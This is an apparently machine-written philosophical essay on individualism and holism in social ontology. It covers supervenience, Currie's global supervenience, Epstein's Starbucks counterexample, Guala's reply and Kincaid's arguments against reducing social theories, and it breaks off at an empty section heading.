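# Supervenience, individualism and holism: from Currie, Kincaid and Pettit to group agency in AI collectives

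## What do individualists about society claim?

Individualism about society is a family of views in philosophy and social science on which social life comes down to individual people and the relations between them. Banks, courts, churches and states own property, issue rulings and go to war, but when we look at them we see only people, buildings and paperwork. Holists, who oppose individualism, think institutions and societies have some standing of their own, though they disagree about what it is. The dispute is about how the social world works and how to study it, not whether individual freedom should come first in politics. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic statement of one form of individualism in 1922, warned against confusing the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* recounts. Several prominent Marxists have since taken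 the individualist side.

The phrase "comes down to" is vague, which has caused a lot of trouble. At least three different claims are called individualism, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Three questions about a failed bank

Suppose a bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. It had put its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Worried depositors withdrew their money, and the bank had to sell the bonds at a loss to pay them.

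An individualist will say that the bank's insolvency consists in what a great many people have done, what they believe and what they owe one another. Savers handed over money, clerks recorded it, borrowers signed contracts, and traders will now pay only so much for a bond. The general claim that facts about individuals and their relations fix all social facts is called **ontological individualism** (ontology is the study of what there is). The facts that fix the social facts are called the *individualistic base*. The claim doesn't require anyone to define "insolvent bank" in terms of savers and clerks. Epstein (2014), in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, points out that it concerns the social facts as a whole, so someone can hold it without knowing which facts about individuals correspond to being an investment bank or to having cashed a cheque.

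**Explanatory individualism** is the claim that facts about individuals can fully explain every social fact. Its denial, **explanatory holism**, is the claim that some good social explanations must use social terms. For example, one explanation of a bank's failure cites people. The treasurer bought bonds expecting interest rates to stay low, and each depositor had a reason to withdraw early because they feared that the others would withdraw. Another explanation cites institutions. The central bank raised rates, and the failed bank had paid for long-term assets with deposits repayable on demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, the most common way to distinguish individualist from holist explanations is by the part that does the explaining. "Many individuals withdrew their money at once, so the bank ran out of cash" therefore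 counts as individualist, even though it explains something about a bank.

**Methodological individualism** is the rule that social science should seek only explanations in terms of individuals. An economist who follows it and finds a strong correlation between interest rates and bank failures will keep working until she can explain the failures in terms of what the treasurers and depositors wanted and believed.

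An individualist could be right about what the insolvency consists in and still be wrong about how to explain it. With a different treasurer and entirely different depositors, but the same balance sheet and the same rise in rates, the bank would quite plausibly have failed anyway. An account of this treasurer's hopes and these depositors' fears may be true in every detail and still leave that out, whereas an account of the balance sheet makes it plain. So an explanatory holist can agree that there is nothing to the bank beyond people and their relations. The explanatory individualist may reply that her explanations can mention *types* of people, since any treasurer and any depositors with roughly these beliefs would have brought the bank down. That reply may work, but the fact that banks consist of people is not enough to settle the matter.

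The research rule does not follow from the explanatory claim either. A full explanation in terms of individuals might exist, but we might be unable to find it, or it might be useless for our purpose. For example, a bank supervisor choosing which of several hundred banks to inspect next needs to know their ratios of capital to loans, and details of their treasurers' lives would slow her down. J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper and the most persistent defender of methodological individualism in the 1950s, allowed "half-way" explanations of one large-scale phenomenon by another, such as inflation by full employment, but said they are not "rock-bottom". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Lars Udehn objects that being *able* to explain something through individuals does not mean that one *should*.

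Weber supported the rule for a different reason, which was that people act on motives, and an observer can understand a motive in a way that she cannot understand a price index. This argument is about what social science is for, and it could persuade someone who doubted that every social fact has a complete explanation at the level of individuals.

### What counts as a fact about an individual?

All three claims rely on the phrase "facts about individuals", which is ambiguous. Suppose a committee has ruled against a building project by three votes to two. Individuals cast the votes, and the votes seem to fix the ruling, but raising a hand counts as voting only where there is a committee with rules of procedure. It is therefore unclear whether an individualist who appeals to the votes has eliminated the committee or presupposed it.

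The British sociologist Steven Lukes made this difficulty central to his attack on individualist explanation. In *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, Lukes (1968) ranked the things one can say about a person from least to most social. The least social are brain states and genetic make-up. Next come aggression and gratification, then co-operation, power and esteem, which presuppose some social setting but no particular institution. The most social are cashing cheques, saluting and voting.

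Lukes then posed a dilemma for the individualist. If she bars the most social descriptions, she rules out most of the explanations that people give. He borrowed an example in which a Martian watches one man mark a piece of paper that another has passed him through iron bars. The Martian understands the scene on learning that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip, an explanation that depends on there being banks. If she allows such descriptions, her doctrine becomes harmless but pointless, because the social facts have merely been "swept under the carpet".

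The dilemma is strong against anyone who wants explanations free of all social vocabulary. It is weaker against someone who wants only to exclude social forces that operate independently of individuals, which Lukes suspected was Popper and Watkins's main concern. A version of it is also a problem for the ontological claim, since the more the individualistic base includes, the easier it is to say that the base fixes everything. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, complained that writers seldom make clear whether they mean individuals alone or individuals *plus the relations between them*. Ontological individualism as defined above includes the relations. It would fail without them, because a list of people and their private thoughts leaves out who lent what to whom.

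### Supervenience

Philosophers define "fix" more exactly using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one. In another, the treasurer bought gold instead of bonds, and everything else is as it would be in that case. Possible worlds are a device for keeping track of which facts could hold together, and we need not think of them as places.

One set of facts, the A-facts, **supervenes** on another, the B-facts, when the A-facts cannot differ unless the B-facts also differ. So any two possible worlds with the same B-facts also have the same A-facts.

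A restorer can change the pattern of colours on a canvas only by changing the paint, so the pattern supervenes on the paint. Many people would say that the painting's beauty does too, though this is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours in the same places, but it might not sell for the same price, and El Greco did not paint it. Price and authorship depend on things outside the canvas, so they do not supervene on the paint. Something similar may well be true of banks, whose solvency depends on much more than the people who work in them.

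A property that supervenes on others can stay the same when those others change. A restorer can swap one pigment in a painting for another of exactly the same hue, which changes the paint but not the pattern. Social properties seem to work the same way, since a bank can stay insolvent while its staff and depositors change. When many different arrangements of individuals can make up the same social property, philosophers call this *multiple realization*.

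The word "can" in the definition also has stronger and weaker senses. Two metals at the same temperature cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat, but that is because of a law of physics that might have been different. Two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, whatever the laws of nature. An individualist who claims only that society supervenes on individuals given the actual laws of nature is claiming less than one who says it does so in every possible world.

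Ontological individualism now has a precise form, the claim that social facts supervene on facts about individuals and their relations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism, a football club cannot turn into a golf club unless its members change some of their beliefs or relations. The claim would be false if two possible worlds could match in every fact about individuals and their relations while a bank was solvent in one and insolvent in the other.

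However, to claim supervenience is only to claim that facts vary together in a certain pattern, not to explain why they do. The surface area and volume of spheres supervene on each other, so supervenience alone doesn't establish which depends on the other, or whether either does. Supervenience can also hold trivially. Everything is identical to itself, so no two things can differ in self-identity, and self-identity therefore supervenes even on being an antique. Epstein compares supervenience to an X-ray machine because it is a tool for diagnosing that one thing is built out of another, but is not itself the relation between them.

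For this reason many philosophers now prefer to talk of *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. In Epstein's example, the fact that Barack Obama was president was grounded in his age, his Electoral College majority and his oath of office. But grounding links one fact to a few others, while ontological individualism concerns all the social facts together. Epstein thinks supervenience is still a reasonable way to state the individualist claim for now.

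Supervenience does not provide an explanation either. A complete inventory of everyone connected with the failed bank would include their every belief and unpaid debt. If ontological individualism is true, no possible world with the same facts about individuals everywhere has a solvent bank in its place. Yet someone who read the whole inventory might still not know why the bank failed.

### How the three claims came apart

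The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase "methodological individualism" in 1908 for a position he found in Weber. Émile Durkheim had taken the opposing view in 1895, arguing that the causes of social facts lie in earlier social facts and not in individual minds. The dispute resumed in the 1940s and 1950s, when Friedrich Hayek, Popper and Watkins attacked theories of history in which nations or classes develop according to their own laws. Participants in that debate confused claims about what makes up society with claims about how to explain it. In a 1952 paper, Watkins inferred a principle about how to explain social phenomena from the truism that people create them all. He soon withdrew the inference, as Van Bouwel records in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*, but others have continued to make it. Van Bouwel found it in the introduction to a 2011 volume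 on sociology and calls it the "ontological fallacy".

Goldstein (1958), in *The Two Theses of Methodological Individualism*, objected that Watkins was defending two positions under one name. One of them merely denied that there are group minds and similar entities, which few holists believed in anyway. Ten years later, Lukes distinguished the demand that explanations mention only individuals from three other views: the truism that groups consist of people, the theory that every sentence about an army translates into sentences about soldiers, and the theory that only individuals are real. He did not separate the claim that explanations mentioning only individuals are always available from the rule that researchers should look for no other kind.

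Moral philosophers used the idea of supervenience earlier in the twentieth century, and in 1970 Donald Davidson applied it to the mind, suggesting that mental characteristics depend on physical ones in this sense. It appealed to people who thought that there is no mind without a brain but did not expect neuroscience to replace psychology. In the 1980s Gregory Currie and Harold Kincaid used it to make a parallel claim about society. Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, describes the result as the nearest thing the field has to a received view. On this view, individuals fix the social facts, but this does not require explanations to be about individuals. The ontological claim, that individuals fix the social facts, is widely accepted, but Epstein argued in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) that it is false.

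### What is an agent?

Individualists have often also held that only people *act*. Weber accepted that everyone talks of states and firms as if they were persons with plans, but held that for sociology only individual persons are agents. Watkins suggested that his individualism might simply mean that human beings are the only moving agents in history. Judging such claims requires a definition of an agent that does not assume agents must be human.

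List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in light of those representations. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to the kitchen meets all three conditions. A dog, a company or a robot might meet them too, since the definition leaves open what an agent is made of. It also leaves open whether an agent is conscious or morally responsible, which would need further argument.

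The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that an agent must be flexible. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it reliably turns towards the sun, because it copes with only one kind of variation. He contrasts it with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright, which has to detect each bottle's location, size and orientation and adjust its movements accordingly. He applies the same test to groups. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about their organisation settles what they would do as a group if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A corporation, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change.

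### Words that change their meaning

Writers in this literature use the labels differently, so it helps to check what each one means. Epstein treats "methodological individualism" as an umbrella over the ontological and explanatory claims, while Guala uses it for a thesis about which explanations are legitimate. Lukes later distinguished three doctrines with that name and granted that his 1968 definition fitted only one of them (Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio, *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*). One of the other two has the much milder requirement that large-scale explanations come with an account of the mechanisms among individuals. Using "methodological individualism" only for the research rule, and "explanatory individualism" for the claim about what facts about individuals can explain, avoids most of the confusion.

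"Holism" is even more ambiguous. It can mean that social phenomena exist in their own right, or that social explanations are indispensable, and Baumann (2024), in *The Social and the Individual*, even defends a form of individualism that incorporates both ontological and explanatory holism. The view about explanation is best called "explanatory holism", with "holism" alone reserved for Pettit's thesis that a person's capacity to think depends, and not just causally, on interaction with other people. "Collectivism" is ambiguous too. Some authors use it as another name for explanatory holism, while Pettit uses it for the view that social forces override the beliefs and desires by which people guide themselves. Pettit calls himself both an individualist and a holist, which seems contradictory only if the words are read in their older senses.

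## Do the facts about individuals fix the social facts?

Gregory Currie's article "Individualism and Global Supervenience" (1984) treats ontological individualism as a claim about all individuals taken together. In a passage that Guala quotes, Currie wrote that "the totality of individual facts" determines the totality of social facts, however tangled the relations between institutions and people may be. The word "totality" matters because what a person thinks and does does not fix that person's own place in society.

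Currie also distinguished individual facts from social facts, which helps with the case of the committee that ruled against a building project by three votes to two. On Currie's account, Smith's wish to vote and the movement of his arm are individual facts, but the fact that he voted is social, because raising an arm counts as a vote only in a certain social setting. So the raised arms belong in the individualistic base, and the votes are among the facts that the base is supposed to fix. Currie counted as social any fact about institutions and roles, and any fact about an action with social significance, but Guala thinks this class is much too large.

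### Why one person's facts are not enough

**Local supervenience** is the claim that the individual-level properties of each person or group fix that person's or group's social properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* gives a strong and a weak form of this kind of relation. In the strong form, any two people with exactly the same individual-level properties have exactly the same social properties, even if they live in different possible worlds. The weak form requires this only of people in the same world.

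Currie used political office as a counterexample. "My being Prime Minister", he wrote, "is not just a matter of what I think and do", because it also depends on what others think and do. The philosopher Daniel Little discusses the passage in *Supervenience and the social* (2015).

Suppose that a country's constitution lets parliament dismiss the Prime Minister by a simple vote. The Prime Minister, Anna Reed, is alone in her study, drafting a speech. In World 1, parliament is debating fishing quotas. In World 2, it voted five minutes ago to dismiss her, but she has not yet heard. Reed's brain is in the same state in both worlds, and she is writing the same sentence. In both, she believes she is Prime Minister, but her belief is true only in World 1. If local supervenience were true, there could be no such pair of worlds.

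The weak form also fails. A single world could contain a Prime Minister and a deluded woman in another town whose thoughts and movements that afternoon happen to match the Prime Minister's exactly. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* corrects some flaws in earlier arguments against local supervenience but reaches the same conclusion for a broad range of social properties.

The same is true of groups. In Little's example of a baseball game, the Boston Red Sox could pitch, swing and catch well enough to beat the New York Yankees and still lose, because the league later found their pitcher ineligible and made them forfeit.

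Someone trying to save local supervenience by counting "being such that parliament has not dismissed Anna Reed" among Reed's own properties would be including facts about the whole country in the description of one woman. Everybody else in World 1 has that property too.

### Everybody at once

Currie's alternative was **global supervenience**: any two possible worlds alike in all their individual-level facts are alike in all their social facts. To put it formally, let I be the set of individual-level properties and S the set of social properties. Then

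> S globally supervenes on I if and only if, for any worlds w₁ and w₂, if w₁ and w₂ have the same worldwide pattern of distribution of I-properties, they have the same worldwide pattern of distribution of S-properties.

Reed's two worlds are consistent with global supervenience. Several hundred members of parliament raised their hands in World 2 but listened to a speech in World 1, so the worlds differ in their individual-level facts and can also differ socially. A counterexample would need two worlds in which every member of parliament, voter and messenger is exactly the same, but Reed is Prime Minister in only one.

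We can imagine sorting all the possible worlds into boxes, so that two worlds share a box only if they match in every individual-level fact. If global supervenience is true, no box contains two worlds that differ socially. A social claim, such as that at least one country has a prime minister, is then either true in every world in a given box or false in every world in it. So the claim is equivalent to one about individuals, namely that our world is in one of the boxes where the social claim is true. Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, use this kind of sorting to work out what sort of dependence the relation guarantees. Nobody could write down the list of boxes, because it may be infinite and the label on each box would have to be a full inventory of everyone who ever lived in the worlds inside.

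Currie's formula doesn't specify a time, and its "totality" of facts about individuals is most naturally read as including past facts, about the dead as well as the living. Epstein makes this explicit in his own version, which covers "present and historical" individual-level properties.

If facts about individuals fix the social facts, they must include facts about people in the past. Whether a piece of paper is a dollar bill depends partly on who printed it and where, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Suppose that a perfect counterfeit has circulated for thirty years, the forger is dead, and nobody suspects anything. In another possible world, the government printed an identical note, and everyone alive today thinks and acts just as they do in the first. Only the government's note is a dollar, and since the people now living don't differ between the two worlds, the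 difference must lie in who printed the note. Coming from the right press is part of what it is to be a dollar, and not just a cause of what happened later.

### Kim's wayward atom

Global supervenience is a weak relation, and the philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim thought it too weak to count as dependence at all. Writing about minds and matter, he asked readers to imagine a world physically just like ours except that one hydrogen atom in deep space is slightly out of place. Because the two worlds are not physically identical, the global supervenience of minds on matter puts no limit on how much they can differ mentally, and is consistent with the second world containing no minds.

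The objection carries over to society. Suppose the only difference between individuals in another world and those in ours is that one shepherd scratches his ear a second later. As far as global supervenience goes, that world could have no governments, money or marriages, even though everyone else in it thinks and behaves exactly as people do here. It would be odd to say that society depends on individuals in such a world.

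Kim also described a case in which someone in our own world is your molecule-for-molecule duplicate but has no mind. It is alarming if a theory of the mind permits this, but a theory of political office should permit the equivalent, because a Prime Minister and her deluded double can be exact duplicates even though only one of them holds office.

Paull and Sider replied that the argument about the atom proves too much. Even a stronger relation, on which each person's own physical state fixes that person's mind, does not by itself rule out a man who differs from George Bush by one displaced atom in the brain and has no mind. If such cases defeated global supervenience, they would defeat every kind of supervenience.

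Paull and Sider also thought that Kim had looked at too few worlds. Global supervenience is a claim about every pair of possible worlds, and Kim had considered one pair. They assume that if something can exist as part of a larger world, an exact duplicate of it could exist all by itself. To apply this to the shepherd, we can compare our world with the world of the late scratch, setting the shepherd aside in each. The remainders are the same, person for person, but one has governments and the other has none. By Paull and Sider's assumption, there are two further possible worlds, one for each remainder, containing a duplicate of that remainder and nothing else.

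If what goes on inside the remainder settles whether there are governments, then one of the new worlds has governments and the other doesn't, though the two match in every individual-level fact. That contradicts global supervenience, so anyone who accepts it must say that the world Kim's objection calls for is impossible. If what goes on inside the remainder doesn't settle whether there are governments, then every government on Earth depends on when one shepherd scratches his ear. This would be astonishing, but it would still be a very strict form of dependence on an individual.

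Paull and Sider made up a property to show how strange dependence can be. Suppose the universe contains exactly one zillion atoms. A creature has a "schmind" if it has two legs and the universe contains no more than one zillion atoms. Adding one atom anywhere would make every schmind disappear, although the physical facts completely determine who has one.

A small difference among individuals often comes with a large social difference. If one member of the committee had voted the other way, the building project would have gone ahead, and a few hundred ballots can decide a national election. In such cases we can usually point to the rule that connects the two differences. The shepherd example seems absurd because we know of no rule connecting the shepherd's ear with governments.

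That knowledge doesn't come from global supervenience, however. Paull and Sider say that we can dismiss the bizarre cases because of our rough grasp of what it takes for something to have a mind, together with principles about what is possible. The same goes for governments, so the reply successfully defends global supervenience but doesn't make it any more informative.

### Weaker and stronger versions

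Whether two worlds have the "same pattern of distribution" also depends on how we pair off the things in them. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, imagines one world containing only a red cube and a blue sphere, and another containing only a blue cube and a red sphere. The worlds match in shape but not in colour if we pair cube with cube, and in colour but not in shape if we pair red with red.

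Sider (1999) distinguished two versions of global supervenience in *Global Supervenience and Identity across Times and Worlds*, and philosophers now usually list three. On the weak version, if some pairing preserves all the individual-level properties, then some pairing, perhaps a different one, preserves all the social properties. On the intermediate version, a single pairing must preserve both. On the strong version, *every* pairing that preserves the individual-level properties must preserve the social ones too.

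The weak version guarantees too little for an individualist. If being Prime Minister were the only social property, it would ensure that matching worlds had the same number of Prime Ministers, but not that the corresponding people held the office. The strong version may be too demanding. If the base contains only properties of people and relations between people, we could pair each person with herself and a dollar bill with a paper napkin. This would preserve everything in the base, because neither the bill nor the napkin has any of the base properties. The strong version would then require the napkin to be a dollar. The intermediate version avoids both results, but Leuenberger shows that it isn't transitive, since A can supervene on B and B on C without A supervening on C. He concludes that none of the three fits the concept perfectly.

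### What belongs in the base?

The napkin example caused trouble because the base contained only people. Deciding what else the base should include is harder than choosing a version of supervenience, and Epstein thinks it is the most neglected part of the subject.

Hodgson insisted on adding relations between people to the base, but some relations already follow from facts about each person. In one of Epstein's examples, Bob is four inches taller than Carol. This follows from the fact that Bob is six feet tall and Carol is five foot eight. Both heights are *intrinsic* properties, which a person has regardless of what the rest of the world is like. Hodgson pointed out that people play games with shared rules and acquire their habits of thought from others. Epstein replies that facts like these might also follow from the intrinsic properties of everyone in the population taken together, so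 they don't prove that the base needs relations.

Some social facts seem to depend on more than what each person is like taken alone. Two people in different cities can each make the movements of shaking hands without agreeing to anything, because how each body moves doesn't determine who is near whom. Epstein adds that people need goods to trade and something like air to carry their speech, and that on many philosophers' views a person's beliefs depend partly on her surroundings. A plausible individualism must therefore count some *extrinsic* properties, meaning those that depend on things outside the person, among the facts about individuals.

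An individualist can't include all the extrinsic properties of individuals in the supervenience base. Epstein, writing in 2012, noted that each of his readers had the extrinsic property of being such that Spain was close to defaulting on its debt. If that counts as a fact about an individual reader, the base already includes facts about Spain's public finances. Everything supervenes on itself, so an individualist who puts social facts into the base makes her thesis trivially true. She also can't include social structures on the ground that they are only patterns of interaction between people, which is roughly what Hodgson did, because whether they are only that is the question at issue.

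A strict individualist can use some social words to describe the facts about individuals in her base. "The first thought that the Prime Minister had this morning" uses a political office to pick out a thought, but the thought is still an event in one woman's head. "Reed employs Shah" does not belong in her base, because there is no employment without pay and contracts. She must also leave out debts, even though it is natural to say that a bank's insolvency consists partly in what people owe one another. Instead, she has to include who handed what to whom, what they said and signed, and what borrowers, lenders and bailiffs are disposed to do if nobody pays. She does not have to list all these facts, but they must be enough to fix the insolvency without adding the debts.

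Smith's desire to vote is a harder case. Currie counted it as a fact about the individual, with some reason. A child can want to meet a unicorn although there are none, so perhaps Smith could want to vote in a world without votes. But it is hard to see how anyone would acquire that desire in a world that had never had a committee or an election. If the desire requires institutions, and is not merely caused by them, the facts about individuals presuppose some of the social facts they are supposed to fix.

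In 1991 Little defined social entities as "nothing but ensembles of individuals in various relations to one another". In *Is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology* (2023) he has a similar worry and is no longer fully confident of this, because people become the actors they are through contact with their communities. That need not make individualism circular, since parents and teachers shape a child by doing and saying things, and a base that includes past facts about individuals already contains what they did. The threat is serious only if individuals depend on their communities in a more than causal way. Epstein complains that writers who call the individual "socially constituted" often leave it unclear whether they mean this stronger dependence.

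### A power failure at Starbucks

Epstein's main objection concerns things other than people. His best-known example, which Guala quotes at length, is from *The Ant Trap* (2015). A power spike hits Starbucks shops late one night. Blenders and refrigerators break, the ice melts and the milk spoils. The company is already struggling and has too little insurance, so the loss pushes its assets below its liabilities, and it becomes insolvent while its owners, employees and accountants are asleep.

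In another possible world, the current stayed steady. At four in the morning, each person has the same past, lies in the same position and dreams the same dream in both worlds. The facts about individuals are the same, but Starbucks is solvent in only one world. Even weak global supervenience fails, because one world has one more insolvent company than the other.

An individualist might answer that assets are worth whatever people will pay for them, so that their value is a fact about people after all. But people would pay the same for fresh milk in both worlds, and the same (presumably nothing) for sour milk. A company's total assets are

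> p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

where each q is the quantity of some good the company owns and each p is its price. Perhaps what people want and believe fixes all the prices. The power spike left the prices alone and reduced the quantities of fresh milk and working refrigerators. If Starbucks had assets of $104 million and liabilities of $100 million, a loss of $5 million in milk and machinery would be enough, with no change in anybody's mind.

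She might also point out that the managers will unlock the doors at six and find the mess, and from then on people in the two worlds will think and do different things. If the base covers the future as well as the past, the worlds don't match and the counterexample fails. Epstein's formula covers only the present and the past, but Paull and Sider, for instance, take sameness of distribution to cover all of time. Including the future still doesn't help much, because it makes the company's insolvency at four o'clock depend on what a manager sees at six, which seems the wrong way round. The reply also fails if a flood washes away all the damaged shops at five, before anyone has looked inside. Nobody will ever know about the spike or act differently because of it, but at four o'clock the company was still insolvent in one world and solvent in the other.

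*Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* has simpler examples. Without cellos there would be no cellists, whatever Yo-Yo Ma and the rest of us thought and did. George W. Bush won the 2000 presidential election partly because of "hanging chads", the half-punched bits of card that Florida's counting machines failed to register. Whether a ballot has a hole in it is a fact about the ballot, not the voter. Epstein doesn't claim that every social fact is like this. Guala gives a man's racism as an exception, if racism is simply prejudice, because the man's attitudes are enough to make him a racist.

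### Can the individualist add the milk?

The obvious repair is to put the refrigerators and the milk into the base. *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* argues that even a base widened to include people's practices and local surroundings does not fix some social facts. A company's main asset could be a satellite that breaks down hundreds of miles from the nearest person. To cover every such case, the individualist would have to keep adding physical facts to the base, with no obvious place to stop.

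Once she has added all of them, Epstein argues, her thesis has turned into physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the others. Physicalism may well be true. But a holist who thinks that nations develop according to laws of their own can accept it too, provided that nations are physical things. It gives individual people no special role, and giving them one was the point of individualism. (Epstein distinguishes all this from the question of what "anchors" social facts, meaning what puts in place the rules for counting as money or as a president.)

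Some individualists are willing to include material things. Guala calls their view "extended individualism", a term he takes from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, and it has some historical support. Watkins wrote in 1959 that the only causal factors in history are human beings "together with their material resources and environment". Hayek said that one could not account for social wholes by the interaction of their parts alone, without their interaction with an outside world. These writers were attacking the idea of collective minds, not material things like a broken refrigerator. For the opposing view, Guala quotes the sociologist Keith Sawyer, who defines individualism as the view that "only individuals exist", and Little's definition from 1991. Guala has some sympathy with the extended view but thinks the disagreement is about more than a label.

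The extended individualist still has to tell Epstein where she would stop adding material things to the base. The natural limit, things that people own or use, doesn't work, because owning is a social relation and so can't go into the base, and because nobody may be using the satellite when it fails. She could instead include things that people have made or have plans for. That might cover most cases, but it would leave out an undiscovered seam of copper under a mining company's land.

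### Which social facts does the thesis need?

In his own reply, Guala grants Epstein the narrow base of facts about individuals but denies that individualists ever had to account for every social fact. He thinks they are committed only to a claim about *projectible* properties, those that support prediction and explanation, so that what we learn from some cases carries over to others. Price is an example, since people tend to buy less of something when its price goes up. By contrast, being a cellist, or having voted by raising an arm rather than by marking a paper, seems of little use to any general theory.

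Guala borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Shapiro to show why this matters. Some corkscrews are steel and some are aluminium, but both kinds pull corks because they are rigid, so the choice of metal makes no difference for this purpose. Similarly, many of the facts that help make up a social event contribute nothing to the patterns that social scientists study. Economics has no law about melted ice. It is concerned with revenues, costs and profitability, and in those terms the power spike is only the trigger of a process that could have begun in countless other ways. The company's capacity to produce value for its stakeholders is what matters in the end, and Guala says that value is an individualistic property in standard economic theory.

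Guala looks for a social science that needs material properties and doesn't find one. Economists who write about technology tend to define it as knowledge, which people have, rather than as machines. Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and others developed from the 1980s, puts microbes and railways in the same networks as people. But its proponents deny that they are looking for causal generalizations, so Guala regards it as a guide to writing case studies. He thinks the burden is on Epstein's side to show that adding material properties would make social science better at prediction and explanation.

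This is a good answer to the cellists. It is less convincing about Starbucks, because insolvency looks like a projectible property. If a company is insolvent, we can predict, fallibly, that it will miss payments, that lenders will demand better terms and that it may close. Guala would presumably say that these predictions work because of what creditors want and expect, whatever physical accident started the trouble. That is true of the lenders' demands. But a coffee company with no working refrigerators will sell less and run short of cash even if no creditor knows they have failed. The quantity of equipment it has affects its costs and revenues, and the theory that value depends on people's preferences is a theory about prices. A defender of Guala could say that economics takes such quantities as given and explains only how people respond to them. That may be right, but a division of labour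 within economics doesn't show that individuals fix how much a company has.

The reply also narrows Currie's thesis, which was about the totality of social facts, to a selection of them that changes as social science does. Guala aims to show only that individualism is harder to refute than Epstein supposes, and he admits that it is "not an innocent assumption" that explanations in social science must rest on general causal theories. Someone writing the history of Starbucks, for example, would certainly want to mention the power failure.

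The argument continues, and *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) offers two more responses to the objection from physical factors. Others doubt that social scientists need to wait for the outcome. The economist Robert Sugden, reviewing Epstein's book in *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences* (2015), rejects the idea that one should settle what the social world is made of before building models of it. Little finds Epstein's case against supervenience powerful but isn't sure that much follows from it. He says in *Supervenience and the social* that sociologists can keep explaining social outcomes by tracing how people act on one another, but should stop using the word "supervenience" to describe this.

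## Can social theories be reduced to theories about individuals?

An individualist who found a base that fixes every social fact might expect economics and sociology to become, at least in principle, branches of the theory of how individuals behave. Kincaid (1986), in *Reduction, Explanation, and Individualism*, accepted that individuals fix the social facts but thought that nobody could reduce social theories to theories about individuals, for much the same reasons that nobody can reduce talk of minds to physics.

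### What a reduction needs

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the standard account of reduction in 1961. One theory *reduces* to another when we can derive its laws from the other theory's laws. The two theories usually use different terms, so the derivation also needs *bridge principles* that link the two sets of terms. For example, physicists can derive laws about the temperature of a gas from laws about moving molecules, but only after linking "temperature" to the molecules' average energy of motion.

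Suppose economists had established that fragile banks suffer runs when interest rates rise, where a "fragile" bank is one that has lent for the long term money that its depositors can demand at once. A reduction would look like this:

> 1. A bank is fragile if and only if the people connected with it are in arrangement P.
> 2. A bank suffers a run if and only if the people connected with it are in arrangement Q.
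> 3. When interest rates rise, people in arrangement P come to be in arrangement Q.
>
> Therefore, when interest rates rise, fragile banks suffer runs.

Line 3 belongs to the theory of individuals, and lines 1 and 2 are bridge principles. ("Interest rates" would need a bridge principle of its own.)

Line 1 only has to pick out the same banks as "fragile bank" does, by scientific law and not by luck. It doesn't have to give the term's meaning. Maurice Mandelbaum argued in 1955 that nobody can define a bank teller without mentioning banks, or a bank without mentioning contracts and legal tender, which need further social terms. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a bridge principle requires less than a translation. Chemists link "water" and "H₂O" even though the two terms differ in meaning. An argument against reduction therefore has to show more than Mandelbaum did.

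### Kincaid's obstacles

Kincaid's best-known argument relies on multiple realization. He gave revolutions, bureaucracies and peer groups as examples, and said that "any number of different relations between individuals" could make one up. The scholars who ran imperial China's civil service formed a bureaucracy, and so do the staff of a modern tax office, but a description of what the scholars believed and did to one another would not fit the tax office. Instead of a single arrangement P, the individualist would need a list:

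> x is a bureaucracy if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who applied this argument in 1974 to all the sciences above physics, called such a list a "wild disjunction". A disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or". Fodor held that laws connect kinds of thing, and that a list like this doesn't pick out a kind. Being a bureaucracy also can't be the same property as both P₁ and P₂, since those are different properties.

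Reduction also faces a problem in the opposite direction, because one arrangement of individuals can make up different social things. Ohta (1999), in *付随性と説明の十分性について*, a Japanese article on supervenience and explanation, sets out the cases that Kincaid used in *Supervenience and Explanation* (1988). In one of them, Mendel's genes and sequences of DNA match many to many. Similarly, twenty people who raise their arms in a hall may be voting, bidding at an auction or stretching. A bridge principle for "vote" therefore has to describe the people's history and surroundings as well as the people themselves, and it is hard to say how much it would have to include.

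A single base can also fix several properties, as the molecular structure of water fixes both its transparency and its conductivity. If bridge principles linked both properties to the same molecular description, we could not tell from that description that water causes a short circuit by conducting rather than by being transparent. Similarly, one set of dealings among people might make a company both insolvent and old-fashioned, though only the insolvency frightens its lenders.

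Another difficulty is that descriptions that seem to be about individuals can contain hidden social information. Kincaid draws a parallel with biology, where some of an organism's properties may depend on how it is adapted to its environment, which we can't describe in purely physical terms. As with Lukes's cheques and salutes, a description of clerks who obey their superiors and write to taxpayers already involves the office and the state. This would be a difficulty even if there were only one way to make up a bureaucracy. Lin (2013), in *Salmon's Methodological Individualism*, credits Kincaid and Sawyer jointly with this objection and the related point that what a person is doing often depends on the social context.

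### How far supervenience gets

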